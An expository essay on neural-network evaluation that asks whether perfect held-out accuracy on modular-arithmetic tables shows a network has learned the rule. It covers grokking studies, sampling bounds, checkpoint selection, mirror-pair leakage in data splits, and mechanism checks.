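# Does perfect test accuracy show that a network has learned the rule? Held-out splits and mechanism checks in algorithmic tasks

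## What a test score can and cannot say about a learned rule

An algorithmic task is a problem in which a fixed rule gives every input exactly one right answer. Adding two numbers and sorting a list are algorithmic tasks, but captioning a photograph is not, because many captions will do. Neural network researchers like these tasks because they can mark any answer right or wrong without a human judge. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) hope that a good enough learning method should be able to recover the "true" algorithm from examples, meaning one that works on all inputs and not just typical ones, because a simple algorithm has a defined output for every conceivable input. It is harder to establish that a network has learned such an algorithm than that it has passed a test.

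### A table with blanks

Addition modulo 5 is about as small as a useful example gets. The inputs are two numbers from 0 to 4, and the answer is the remainder when 5 divides their sum, so 3 + 4 gives 2. There are 5 × 5 = 25 possible inputs, and one table holds them all. Six answers are missing from this copy:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 |
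| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | ? | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? |

To train a network on this task, a researcher would show it the 19 filled cells (the training data) and hold back the six blanks (the held-out data). The split is the rule that divides the inputs into these two sets. Held-out accuracy, or test accuracy, is the share of held-out inputs that the network answers correctly, so a network that fills five of the six blanks correctly scores 83%.

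In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables like this for a range of operations, many of them on numbers modulo 97. They picked the training cells at random and compared filling in the rest to solving a Sudoku puzzle. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol rather than as digits, so nothing in the input showed that 3 comes after 2. A network could learn a symbol's properties only from the equations containing it.

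A network computes its answers using many adjustable numbers called weights. Each training step runs the network on some training cells, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Training repeats this step thousands of times. For each input, the network computes a score, or logit, for every possible answer and replies with the highest-scoring one. Suppose that for 1 + 1 the logits of the answers 0 to 4 are 1.2, 0.3, 6.1, 2.0 and −0.5. The network replies 2, which is right. The margin is the right answer's logit minus the highest other logit, here 6.1 − 2.0 = 4.1. A negative margin means a wrong reply. Accuracy is the share of inputs with a positive margin, however large or small.

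Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Power and colleagues shrank weights by one part in a thousand per step in most of their runs. A weight keeps its size only if the updates that reduce training error offset this shrinkage, so weight decay favours solutions that fit the data with small weights.

A network can fit the table cells it trains on long before it answers any others correctly. Power and colleagues trained one network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its held-out accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. They named this late rise grokking. It did not occur for the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where no network generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table to train on. Those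 networks had in effect memorised their training cells.

### Three claims

The statement that a network with 100% held-out accuracy has learned the rule can mean several things. The same is true of similar statements, such as when the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) treats grokking as a sign that networks can go beyond memorisation and learn the underlying principles of their data. The *correctness claim* is that the network gives the right answer on every input in a stated domain. The *inference claim* is that the network worked out answers it was not trained on. The *algorithm claim* is that the network computes its answers by a particular procedure, such as adding and taking a remainder. Each can be true where another is false, as a few toy programs show.

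A program that stores all 25 answers and looks up the one it needs will pass an exhaustive check, which runs it on every input in the full table. The correctness claim therefore holds, even though the program performs no addition. It scores 100% on the six blanks because somebody typed in those answers. A held-out score therefore supports the inference claim only if the held-out answers could not have reached the network. If the program stored only the 19 training answers, the held-out test would reveal the missing answers, because the program would have nothing to return for the blanks and random guesses would be right one time in five.

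Two programs that do add modulo 5 can work in different ways. The subtracting program adds in the ordinary way and takes away 5 if the sum is 5 or more. The counting program starts at a and moves up one place b times, going from 4 back to 0. They give the same answers on all 25 inputs in the table, so those answers can't show which program produced them, yet a correct description of how one works is false of the other. Neither supports an inference claim, since a programmer supplied the rule. For 7 and 6, which are outside the table, the right answer modulo 5 is 3, but the subtracting program returns 8, and the counting program, which never lands on 4, returns 13. Both programs are correct on the 25 inputs but can be wrong on others, so a correctness claim has to name its domain.

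One can even fill the blanks in the table above without adding. Every row and column of the full table contains each number exactly once. Rows 0, 1, 2 and 4 each lack one number. Row 3 lacks 0 and 3, and the columns determine where each goes. A Sudoku player who had never heard of addition would infer all six unseen answers correctly, giving perfect held-out accuracy, but the claim that the player was adding would still be false.

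Philosophers of language have met the same difficulty. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on how people and networks combine familiar parts into new wholes, retells an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. A speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, or might know 100 separate facts, one for each sentence. Some philosophers, including W. V. O. Quine, doubted that any evidence could distinguish these two cases. Evans thought an investigator could do so by examining the speaker's internal states, or by introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker understood the other sentences that contain it. Testing a network on held-out cells is a milder version of the new-name test, because it uses new pairs of familiar symbols.

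### How many inputs there are

The correctness claim is the easiest of the three to settle when the domain is small. A person can check 25 answers by hand. A computer can check all 9,409 cells of the table modulo 97 in moments, or all 12,769 cells of the table for addition modulo 113, the task used in a much-studied experiment.

Even a finite set of inputs can be too large to test in full. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A task such as adding numbers of any length has infinitely many possible inputs. In both cases, a tester can only try a sample.

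Statistics gives a simple bound on what a clean sample shows. Suppose the network errs on a fraction p of inputs and a tester draws n inputs independently at random. The chance that all n answers are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true error rate were higher than this, n tests would produce at least one error more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests and calculates that with 299 tests, a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance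 of being wrongly cleared.

For n = 1,000 the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so a network that answers 1,000 random questions without a mistake may still get up to about three in every thousand wrong. That is good enough for many purposes, but it is weak evidence for a claim of correctness. On Dijkstra's multiplier, 0.3% of the domain is about 54 trillion wrong products. Pushing the bound below one wrong product would take about three times as many random tests as there are pairs, so it would be quicker to test every pair once.

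The bound also applies only to the error rate among inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so Kaur lists as a separate requirement that test inputs represent the inputs met in use. A random test of any practical size can miss an error confined to a rare kind of input, as Price and colleagues found with networks that added long random numbers almost perfectly. If the held-out set contains every input that training left out, perfect scores on the training and held-out sets amount to an exhaustive check, and no sampling error remains.

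### Behaviour or internals

People can accept all of this arithmetic and still disagree about what it takes to say that a network has learned a rule.

On the behavioural view, "generalisation" is a name for what a system does with new inputs, so once it has answered enough of them correctly, there is no further question about whether it really generalises. In a passage quoted in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Michael Dummett took a similar view of language: if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, one could credit it with knowing the language as rightly as a human, however different its mechanism. This fits common sense, since nobody denies that a child who counts on her fingers can add. Defenders of the view can also point out that studying a system's internals still involves observing its behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*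 (2025) observes that researchers often work out what a component does by intervening on it, for example by ablation (removing or replacing part of the computation), and then watching how the model's behaviour changes. *Position* (2026), which defends behavioural tests, grants that work on internals can support strong causal claims about one system, but finds such results hard to turn into descriptions that hold across tasks and settings. It treats the two kinds of evidence as complementary.

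On the internals view, the claim that a network has learned a rule is a claim about how it produces its answers. Supporting that claim therefore requires a mechanism check, a test of the network's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). Block argued that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behaviour, yet one could be intelligent and the other not because of how they process information. The internals view requires only that some procedures, such as looking up stored answers, do not count as having learned the rule. More than one method could still count, and Block agreed that Martians would be no less intelligent for having a very different psychology.

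A more practical argument for the same view does not depend on what "intelligent" means. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, stress that passing a test is at best evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. They cite a task from psychology in which an animal sees two matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Researchers had taken success as proof that the animal grasped the relation "same". Later experiments showed that some animals were responding to entropy, a measure of how varied a set of items is. Vegner and colleagues want evidence about a network's internal representations because it is so hard to design a task that only the intended ability can solve.

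Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to demonstrate the problem by training two copies of a small language model to turn English requests into database queries. The requests used synonyms of the real column names, so a model was supposed to consult the schema, a description of the database. One copy had the schema during training. The other never did, yet it got 93.5% of table and column names right on test requests that also came without the schema. Habibi and colleagues conclude that accuracy cannot show whether a model uses the intended algorithm, and propose a mechanism check that looks for a consistent, localised effect of the schema word inside the model.

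They overstate how well their numbers support that conclusion. The mechanism check passed 76% of cases for the copy trained with the schema, but also 59% for the copy trained without it. A behavioural test that withheld the schema separated the two copies far more sharply. The copy trained without the schema produced the exact query 72.1% of the time, and the copy trained with it never did.

The practical difference between the two views depends on whether every input can be tested. If a network passes an exhaustive check of a finite table, the behavioural question is settled, but on the internals view it is still open whether the network learned the algorithm. When the domain is too large to enumerate, both sides accept that a sample can miss failures, but they disagree about the remedy. One remedy is to look for harder test inputs. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*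 (2026) reports new failures of this sort in a network that the researchers Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built to recombine familiar elements. The other remedy is to examine the internal structure, as Dijkstra did for his multiplier. He could only sample the device while it was a black box, which might leave whole classes of critical cases untested, so he concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness had to take that structure into account.

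## Addition modulo 113: when the test covers every remaining input

Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, few enough to test a trained network on all of them. The usual experiment on a task this small trains the network on some inputs and tests it on all the others. It comes from Power and colleagues, who chose the training inputs at random for each run. They tried about a dozen operations, most of them on numbers modulo 97 and the rest on rearrangements of five objects.

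Their transformers had about 400,000 weights, so they could easily store a few thousand answers. The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells, because division by zero is undefined. The network that took close to a million steps to generalise had to fill in half of these cells, or 4,656.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They used 30% of the pairs, about 3,831, for training and tested the network on all the others, about 8,938. The network soon fitted its training pairs, but its held-out accuracy rose to near 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Manir and Rupa (2026) use the same design in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, training on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs modulo 97 and testing on the other 7,527.

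### Two scores, one full table

A perfect result in this design shows that the network computes the right function on the whole table. The argument is short:

1. Every pair in the table is either a training pair or a held-out pair.
2. The network answers every training pair correctly.
3. The same network answers every held-out pair correctly.
4. So the network answers every pair in the table correctly.

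The two tests together check every input, so the 3/n bound on undetected errors does not apply. But each step can fail in practice.

The held-out test may not cover every pair left out of training. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserved up to 7,600 of these pairs for studying the network's internal representations and measured held-out accuracy on the rest. With a modulus of 149 and 40% of the table in training, 13,321 pairs remain, and the reserved set can take more than half of them. A perfect score on the others would be good evidence, though only from a sample, that the network also gets the reserved pairs right.

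The training part also needs checking against the rule, not just the training labels. Power and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 3,000 training cells by replacing their answers with those from other cells. Their networks still reached 100% training accuracy in every experiment, and corrupting up to 1,000 cells made little difference to how well they filled the blanks. A network that reproduces its corrupted labels and fills every blank correctly scores 100% on both parts, yet it is wrong on hundreds of cells.

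Finally, both scores have to come from the same checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights saved at a particular step, because training keeps changing the weights and a network can lose answers it once had. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, saw this in a transformer with two blocks, the repeating units of such networks. The network answered every training pair correctly while its held-out accuracy rose, then began to get some training pairs wrong. Combining an early training score with a late held-out score could therefore give a pair of results that no single checkpoint achieved.

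Even when training and held-out accuracy come from the same epoch, they may not measure the same network. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) update the weights after every batch of 512 training pairs and count the correct answers in each batch just before its update, while dropout randomly disables parts of the network. The training accuracy for an epoch therefore combines answers from many slightly different networks, whereas the held-out accuracy comes from the network at the end of the epoch, with dropout off. This is a reasonable way to measure when learning happens, which was their purpose. To support a claim that a network is correct, it is safer to load one checkpoint, turn dropout off and run all the pairs through it.

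### How many errors a high score can hide

"Near 100%" is not enough for the argument, because a single wrong answer defeats it. One error in 8,938 held-out pairs still gives an accuracy of 99.99%. Rounding and lenient thresholds can hide many more:

| Held-out accuracy as stated | Wrong answers it allows, out of 8,938 |
|---|---|
| 100.00% | 0 |
| 100.0% | up to 4 |
| 100% | up to 44 |
| at least 99% | up to 89 |
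| at least 98% | up to 178 |

The top three rows assume ordinary rounding to the number of decimals shown. Two decimals are enough on a table of this size, but an error count would be better.

For the network modulo 113, the loss settles what the phrase "near 100%" leaves open. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. For a single pair it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If the network replies wrongly, another answer has at least as high a probability, so p is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. One wrong reply among 8,938 pairs therefore adds at least

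0.693 / 8,938 ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻⁵

to the average. Nanda and colleagues report an average held-out loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for their main network, less than a three-hundredth of that. Four more networks that they trained from different random starts have losses between 2.0 and 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. All five must have answered every held-out pair correctly.

They also tested some of their other networks on every input pair, including the training pairs. Five networks for addition modulo 109 scored 100%, with an average loss of 1.94 × 10⁻⁷. By the same arithmetic, a single error among their 59,405 answers would have raised that average at least sixtyfold, so all five networks answered every pair correctly.

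The results for five two-layer transformers are less clear. Their accuracy on the whole table averages 99.6%, or about 50 wrong pairs per network. But according to a note in the same paper, each scored above 99.95% on held-out pairs, so each made at most four errors there. Unless one of these figures is wrong, most of the errors must be on training pairs, which held-out accuracy doesn't measure.

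Many experiments do not aim for perfect accuracy. Song and Ye studied which sizes of transformer show grokking on modular division. They recorded when training accuracy first reached 99% and when held-out accuracy first reached 98%, and treated a gap between the two as delayed generalisation. For other measurements of learning time, they used 99% on the held-out pairs. Modulo 97, with half the division table held out, the 98% threshold allows 93 wrong answers and the 99% threshold allows 46. They chose 98% because some runs stayed above it for many epochs before matching their training accuracy. Their main runs stopped once both accuracies reached 99%, so it is unknown whether further training would have removed the last errors.

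*Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) sorts 585 runs modulo 97 in a similar way. A run counts as grokking if training and held-out accuracy both rise above 99%, more than 500 steps apart. Such a run may still have errors in both the training and held-out parts of the table.

These thresholds work for detecting whether and when a network started to generalise. They are a poor basis for claiming that the network is correct, because the remaining errors may be clustered. In the table modulo 113, each row has 113 cells, of which about 79 are held out under the 30% split. A network could fail on every held-out sum that begins with 7 and still pass a 99% threshold. It could fail on every held-out sum with a 7 in either position, about 158 in all, and still pass a 98% threshold.

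### What the split adds

A researcher could check whether a network gives correct answers without holding out any pairs. The researcher could train it on all 12,769 pairs and then test it on the same pairs, but a network that had only stored the table would pass.

A network that stored its 3,831 training answers and guessed the rest would get about 79 of the 8,938 held-out pairs right, or one in 113. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that a memorised solution has no particular reason to succeed on withheld pairs, whereas a rule-like one should succeed on all of them because the same procedure applies everywhere. A perfect held-out score therefore rules out plain storage. It shows that the network worked out the missing answers from the ones it had, unless it had an easier route, such as reusing the answer to the mirror pair (b, a) for a held-out pair (a, b).

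*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, argues that only the rule generalises across the whole addition table. Its example is a lookup table that stores 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2, all modulo 5, but has no coherent answer for 2 + 4. This is too strong as a general claim, because a person can fill the blanks in a small addition table as they would a Sudoku, without doing any addition.

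The player's method, however, would not be enough to fill in the table modulo 113. Suppose she crosses out every number already visible in a blank's row or column. Each wrong number has a 30% chance of being visible in the row and a 30% chance in the column, so the chance that it is not crossed out is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. That leaves about 55 of the 112 wrong numbers. A network that fills 8,938 such blanks without a mistake must be using more of the table's structure than this, though we can't tell from the score what it uses.

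### Choosing the best checkpoint

For most operations, Power and colleagues report the best held-out accuracy each run reached within 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. In most of machine learning this would be a fault, because the test set stands in for untried inputs. Picking the checkpoint that does best on the test set favours one that happened to suit those inputs, so the score overstates how well the network will do on new ones.

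Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 input pairs. If a checkpoint answers all of them correctly, there are no new inputs on which it could be wrong. This is true however the researcher chose the checkpoint, even if it was the only good one out of a thousand.

The inference claim also holds despite the selection. Choosing the best of a thousand checkpoints makes a lucky result at most a thousand times as likely, but the chance of guessing all 8,938 answers correctly is (1/113)^8,938, which is too small for any realistic amount of selection to offset.

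A perfect score at the best checkpoint doesn't show that the training method reliably produces a correct network. A method's networks might reach 100% at one checkpoint in fifty and stay around 95% at the others. The best score would be 100% in every run, but someone who used the same method and stopped at a fixed step would usually get a flawed network. To show that the method is reliable, a researcher has to fix the stopping rule beforehand and count all the runs, including the failures.

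The number of runs limits a claim about how often training succeeds, just as the number of test questions limits a claim about accuracy. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks on addition modulo 113, and all five succeeded. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 with n = 5 gives a 95% upper bound of 45% on the failure rate p. Their result is conclusive about how those five networks perform on the held-out pairs, but it is weak evidence that another network trained the same way would succeed.

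Song and Ye trained ten networks for each of 1,736 combinations of network size and modulus, and asked in which combinations all ten generalised late. Looking at only five of the ten changed the answer for 76 combinations. They also report that 370 of the 17,360 runs were still unresolved when training ended. Bi and colleagues used 50 random starts per condition, which would lower the bound on the failure rate to about 6% if every run succeeded. But all 50 used the same split of the table into training and test cells, so the bound would apply only to new random starts on that split.

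### Tables that no network completed

When Power and colleagues trained networks on 95% of the table for x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks still did not generalise to the remaining 470 or so cells. Such failures are a useful control because they show that fitting the training cells does not ensure correct answers on the rest, even when very few remain.

The control also helps to rule out that the successes came from a programming mistake that let held-out cells into the training data. The networks could memorise arbitrary answers, so with such a mistake they would have scored well on the held-out cells for every operation, including this one.

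How untidy a formula looks doesn't fully explain the failures. For example, networks did generalise on an operation that divides x by y if y is odd and otherwise subtracts y from x. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) sorted modular functions into those that networks learn easily, those that take a lot of data and training, and those that the networks tried so far could not learn at all.

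Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, proposed a criterion for whether training will succeed. They expect success when the answer has the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), which means that one can transform x and y separately, add the results, and transform the sum. Multiplication of non-zero numbers qualifies, because a suitable logarithm turns a product into a sum. They trained networks on polynomials that meet the criterion and on others that don't, and found a clear difference in held-out performance between the two groups, but they leave a proof for later work.

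They also showed that a network can compute the hard tables. They set the weights of several small networks by formula, one to calculate each term and another to add the terms, and joined them into a larger network that handles arbitrary polynomials of this kind if it is wide enough. The earlier experiments failed because training on 95% of the cells did not find weights that also gave correct answers for the remaining 5%.

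### Outside the table and inside the network

The exhaustive check covers only the inputs in the table. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained has one input symbol for each number from 0 to 112 and one for the equals sign. It has no symbol for 113 or 500, so it cannot take 500 + 7 as input. A person who understands addition modulo 113 could reduce 500 to 48 and then add 7, or add three numbers, or switch to a modulus of 127. The network's perfect score is no evidence that it could do any of these.

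Correct answers to all 12,769 sums also don't identify the procedure that produced them. A stored list would give the same answers as the trained transformer, and so would a two-layer network whose weights are set by a formula instead of training. Doshi and colleagues recount that Gromov had found such a formula, which gives 100% accuracy on addition modulo p. The transformer differs from both in its history, because the held-out split meant it had to infer most of the table from examples. But finding out how it computes a sum requires examining its weights and activations.

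## Mirror pairs and other choices in splitting an addition table

A random split of an addition table often puts a pair (a, b) in the training part and its mirror, (b, a), in the held-out part. A network that trained on 7 + 30 can then answer 30 + 7 without adding, as long as it ignores the order of the two numbers.

Splits meant to prevent memorisation can have the same leak. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) shuffles all 9,409 ordered pairs modulo 97 and trains on half of them, which it calls a "disjoint-pair" split. No pair is in both parts, but about half of the held-out pairs (a, b) have their mirror (b, a) in training.

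### What the order rule alone would score

Suppose a network stores its training answers, copies the mirror's answer where it has one, and guesses everywhere else. If a fraction φ of the table is in training, about φ of the held-out pairs have a mirror there. The network guesses the rest correctly one time in p, where p is the modulus, so its expected held-out accuracy is about

φ + (1 − φ)/p.

If 30% of the addition table modulo 113 is used for training, about 2,660 of the 8,938 held-out pairs have their mirror in the training set, so a network can answer them correctly by copying. Random guessing would get about 56 of the remaining 6,280 right. Together, these give a test accuracy of about 30%, compared with under 1% if no held-out pair had its mirror in the training set.

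The leak can therefore inflate a partial score a great deal, but it cannot produce a perfect one. A network that scores 100% has also answered some 6,280 pairs for which it saw neither order. If m is the share of held-out pairs with a mirror in training and s is the held-out accuracy, the accuracy on the other pairs is at least

(s − m)/(1 − m).

With m = 0.3, a score of 50% guarantees only 29% on the pairs without a mirror, whereas a score of 98% guarantees 97%.

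This reassurance holds only if the split is random. If a researcher trained on every pair with a ≤ b and tested on every pair with a > b, the order rule alone would score 100%.

Some networks ignore the order of the two numbers by design. The fully connected networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* represent each number as an embedding, a list of values that training adjusts. They first add the two embeddings together, so they give the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a). Once one of these networks fits its 1,882 training pairs, it must also get about 1,490 of the 7,527 held-out pairs right, because those are mirrors of training pairs.

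A transformer can tell a + b from b + a, but it uses the same embedding for a number in either position, so it can easily apply the answer it learned for one order to the other. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured this effect in one-block transformers trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 113. When the networks first fitted all their training pairs, their median accuracy across runs was 28% on held-out pairs whose mirror was in the training set and 0.06% on the other held-out pairs. Random guessing would have scored 0.9%.

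### Training without mirrors

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan built a mirror-free split to remove the leak. It puts both orders of a pair in the training set or both in the test set. They compared it with a random split on addition modulo 61, training ten transformers on each from the same initial weights.

| | Random split | Mirror-free split |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 1,227 (33%) | 2,046 (55%) |
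| Distinct training pairs, ignoring order | 1,021–1,039 | 1,038–1,043 |
| Held-out pairs | 2,494 | 1,675 |
| Held-out pairs with a mirror in training | 798–827 | 0 |
| Update at which 90% of mirror pairs were right | 240–520 in eight runs, 711 and 1,615 in the others | – |
| Update at which 10%, 50% and 90% of the other held-out pairs were right | 1,800; 3,500; 5,400 | 1,900; 4,300; 7,600 |
| Final accuracy on all held-out pairs | 99.4–99.9% | 98.99–99.7% |

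On the random split, most networks had learned nearly all the mirror pairs before they got a tenth of the others right. By the end they had learned both kinds. The worst run made at most 16 errors, so its accuracy was at least 98% on the mirror pairs and at least 99% on the others, even if all the errors fell on one kind of pair.

The order rule doesn't help on the mirror-free split, where a network that relied on it would score about 1 in 61. The trained networks got all but 5 to 17 of the 1,675 held-out pairs right, so they must have inferred these answers from other sums. None of the 20 runs finished with a perfect held-out score, so no network is correct on the full table, though training stopped once held-out accuracy had stayed at 99% for long enough.

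The training fractions differ because a mirror-free split uses two training pairs for each sum. At 55%, it contains about as many distinct sums as the random split does at 33%. At 33%, it would contain only 622, and the one network that Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained that way did not generalise within 15,000 updates. They suggest that the number of distinct sums, rather than the number of ordered pairs, determines when held-out accuracy starts to rise. Networks trained on the two splits reached 10% at similar times, which fits this suggestion, but the mirror-free networks took longer to go from 10% to 90%, and nobody has explained why.

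The leak hardly affected the final score, but it distorted the measurement of when the network learned and changed one of the paper's verdicts. A run passed the main criterion if at least 75% of its rise from 10% to 90% held-out accuracy came during a period when the training loss was not falling. On the random split, the mirror pairs had already raised accuracy to between 27% and 34% when that period began. Five of the ten runs failed for this reason alone, and all ten passed when scored only on the pairs without a mirror. With the mirror-free split, nine of ten passed.

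In an earlier experiment, removing mirrors also removed data. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, kept only the pairs with j ≥ i from the table for i + j modulo 53 and trained a two-layer network on half of them. Its held-out accuracy peaked at 85%, although the same kind of network generalised when it trained on half of the full table. Because the smaller table also cut the training data by about half, this difference doesn't show that the original success depended on mirrors.

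A simpler explanation may be that the reduced table gave the network fewer distinct sums to train on. Half of the full table contains about 1,060 distinct sums, but half of the reduced table contains only about 715. When Salah and Yevick raised the training fraction to 80%, or about 1,145 sums, the network generalised again. They also tried a modulus of 75, which makes the reduced table about as large as the original full one. Accuracy rose substantially but did not reach 100%. The training set had about 1,425 distinct sums, more than the one drawn from the original full table, but they made up half of all the sums to be learned instead of three quarters.

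Another drawback of their reduced table is that 52 appears on the left only in the pair (52, 52). The network has separate inputs for the left and right numbers, so if that pair is held out, it never trains the weights for a left-hand 52. A split that puts both orders of a pair in the same set avoids this problem.

### Measuring whether a network respects order

A researcher can also test directly whether a network treats a + b and b + a alike, without changing the split. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, did this with a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. They ran the network on both orders of each pair and checked whether the outputs matched. Under standard training, the network did not respect the commutative law, even on its training pairs, until it grokked. They had expected it to learn this easy property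 before it learned addition.

For a network that already fits its training data, this test measures much the same thing as accuracy on mirror pairs. If both orders are in training, both replies are right and they match. If only one is, they match only when the network gets the held-out mirror right. With m now standing for the accuracy on held-out mirror pairs, the agreement on training pairs is

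φ + (1 − φ)m.

With φ = 0.3, agreement is therefore at least about 30% even if the network gets every held-out mirror wrong.

This makes the result comparable with that of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, whose transformers, trained on addition modulo 61, learned most mirror pairs long before the rest. The two experiments used different update rules, moduli and training fractions, and neither shows which of these differences matters. The results suggest that networks exploit the leak early under some training recipes and barely exploit it under others.

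Passing the commutativity test is weak evidence that a network has learned addition. A network that always outputs 0 passes, and so does an untrained network that sums its two embeddings. A network that multiplies would also pass, since multiplication is commutative too. The test can only show that a network has not learned addition.

Tan and Huang also penalised the network during training when its logits for the two orders of a training pair differed, and it generalised sooner. They take this as a sign that learning the commutative law helps. But when only one order of a pair is in training, the penalty also pushes the network towards the correct answer for the held-out order. With 30% of the table in training, the network effectively receives answers for 1 − 0.7² = 51% of it. Some of the speed-up could come from this extra data. Scoring only the pairs with neither order in training would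 give a cleaner comparison.

The same doubling might explain why Power and colleagues found that operations in which order does not matter, such as x + y and x² + y², tend to need less training data than similar operations in which it does, such as x − y. They suspected the architecture was partly responsible, since a transformer can easily learn a symmetric function by ignoring position.

Bi and colleagues roughly estimated the training fraction at which a statistic of a network's internal representations shifts from its memorising to its generalising pattern: 41.1% for addition, 43.1% for multiplication and 46.5% for subtraction. This ranking agrees with the earlier finding, but the differences are small. With the order rule, 41.1% of the addition table determines 65% of it, so if networks needed a fixed share of known answers, subtraction should need about 65% rather than 46.5%. Bi and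 colleagues say that their data do not isolate an algebraic reason for the differences.

The gap may be small partly because subtraction also has a symmetry, though a less obvious one, a − b = (−b) − (−a). Modulo 5, for example, 3 − 1 and 4 − 2 both give 2. Each pair therefore has a partner with the same answer, as in addition, but a network has to learn which symbols are negatives of each other before it can use the partner.

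Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, built a finer measure from such identities. They compare the full set of probabilities that the network gives to the possible answers, not just its replies. If the probabilities are P for one input and Q for an input that should have the same answer, the violation is the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

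½ [KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P)], where KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q).

The measure is zero only when P and Q are identical. If the network gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one order, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other, its replies match but the violation is about 0.27. The measure also covers associativity, the rule that (x + y) + z equals x + (y + z).

In 20 runs per task, Hwang and Park found that the runs that reached perfect test accuracy were those whose violation fell below a soft threshold. They describe networks as first memorising and then acquiring symmetry, which they argue drives generalisation.

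The threshold is a useful marker, but it cannot establish whether low violation causes generalisation or the reverse. A network that answers every pair correctly and confidently will have almost no violation, whatever made it generalise. Low violation also nearly implies perfect accuracy, because associativity is a much stronger constraint than commutativity. By a standard result in group theory, if a table on a prime number of symbols contains every symbol once in each row and column and is associative throughout, it must be the addition table, possibly with the symbols renamed. The training pairs then almost determine the names.

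Training with the violation as a penalty gives better evidence for a causal role, because it reduced the number of steps to 100% test accuracy across the tasks. The largest speed-up, up to a hundredfold, came in a network trained on 80% of the addition table without weight decay. At that fraction, the order rule alone determines 96% of the answers, so the network had little left to learn from the penalty. The penalty still had to help with the last 4%, since the researchers timed the runs to a perfect score.

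### What other splits rule out

Mirrors are only one of the ways in which a held-out pair can resemble a training pair. Other splits guard against other rival explanations:

| What the researcher holds out | Rival explanation that a high score rules out | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random ordered pairs | The network only stored its training answers | Mirrors inflate partial scores |
| Both orders of a pair together | It stored answers and ignored order | The same training fraction contains fewer distinct sums |
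| A square block of the table | It copied from neighbouring cells | A low score may reflect the gap in the training data |
| All pairs with certain differences b − a | It needed an example with the same difference | Mirrors can leak on a huge scale for some moduli |
| A new random split, drawn after all settings are fixed | The researcher tuned the settings to the held-out pairs | Mirrors leak as in any random split |

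In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) used the block design to test GPT-2, a small language model, on addition modulo 113. The fine-tuned model scored 100% on a random split. They then retrained it without a block of 21 × 21 cells centred on (56, 56). More than 96% of the table was still in training, but accuracy dropped sharply inside the block. Accuracy fell in a similar way in ordinary addition and two other arithmetic tasks, and the drops persisted when the researchers moved or resized the block. Because this block is centred on the diagonal, it contains the mirror of each of its cells, so the model could not fill it in by applying the order rule to sums it saw in training.

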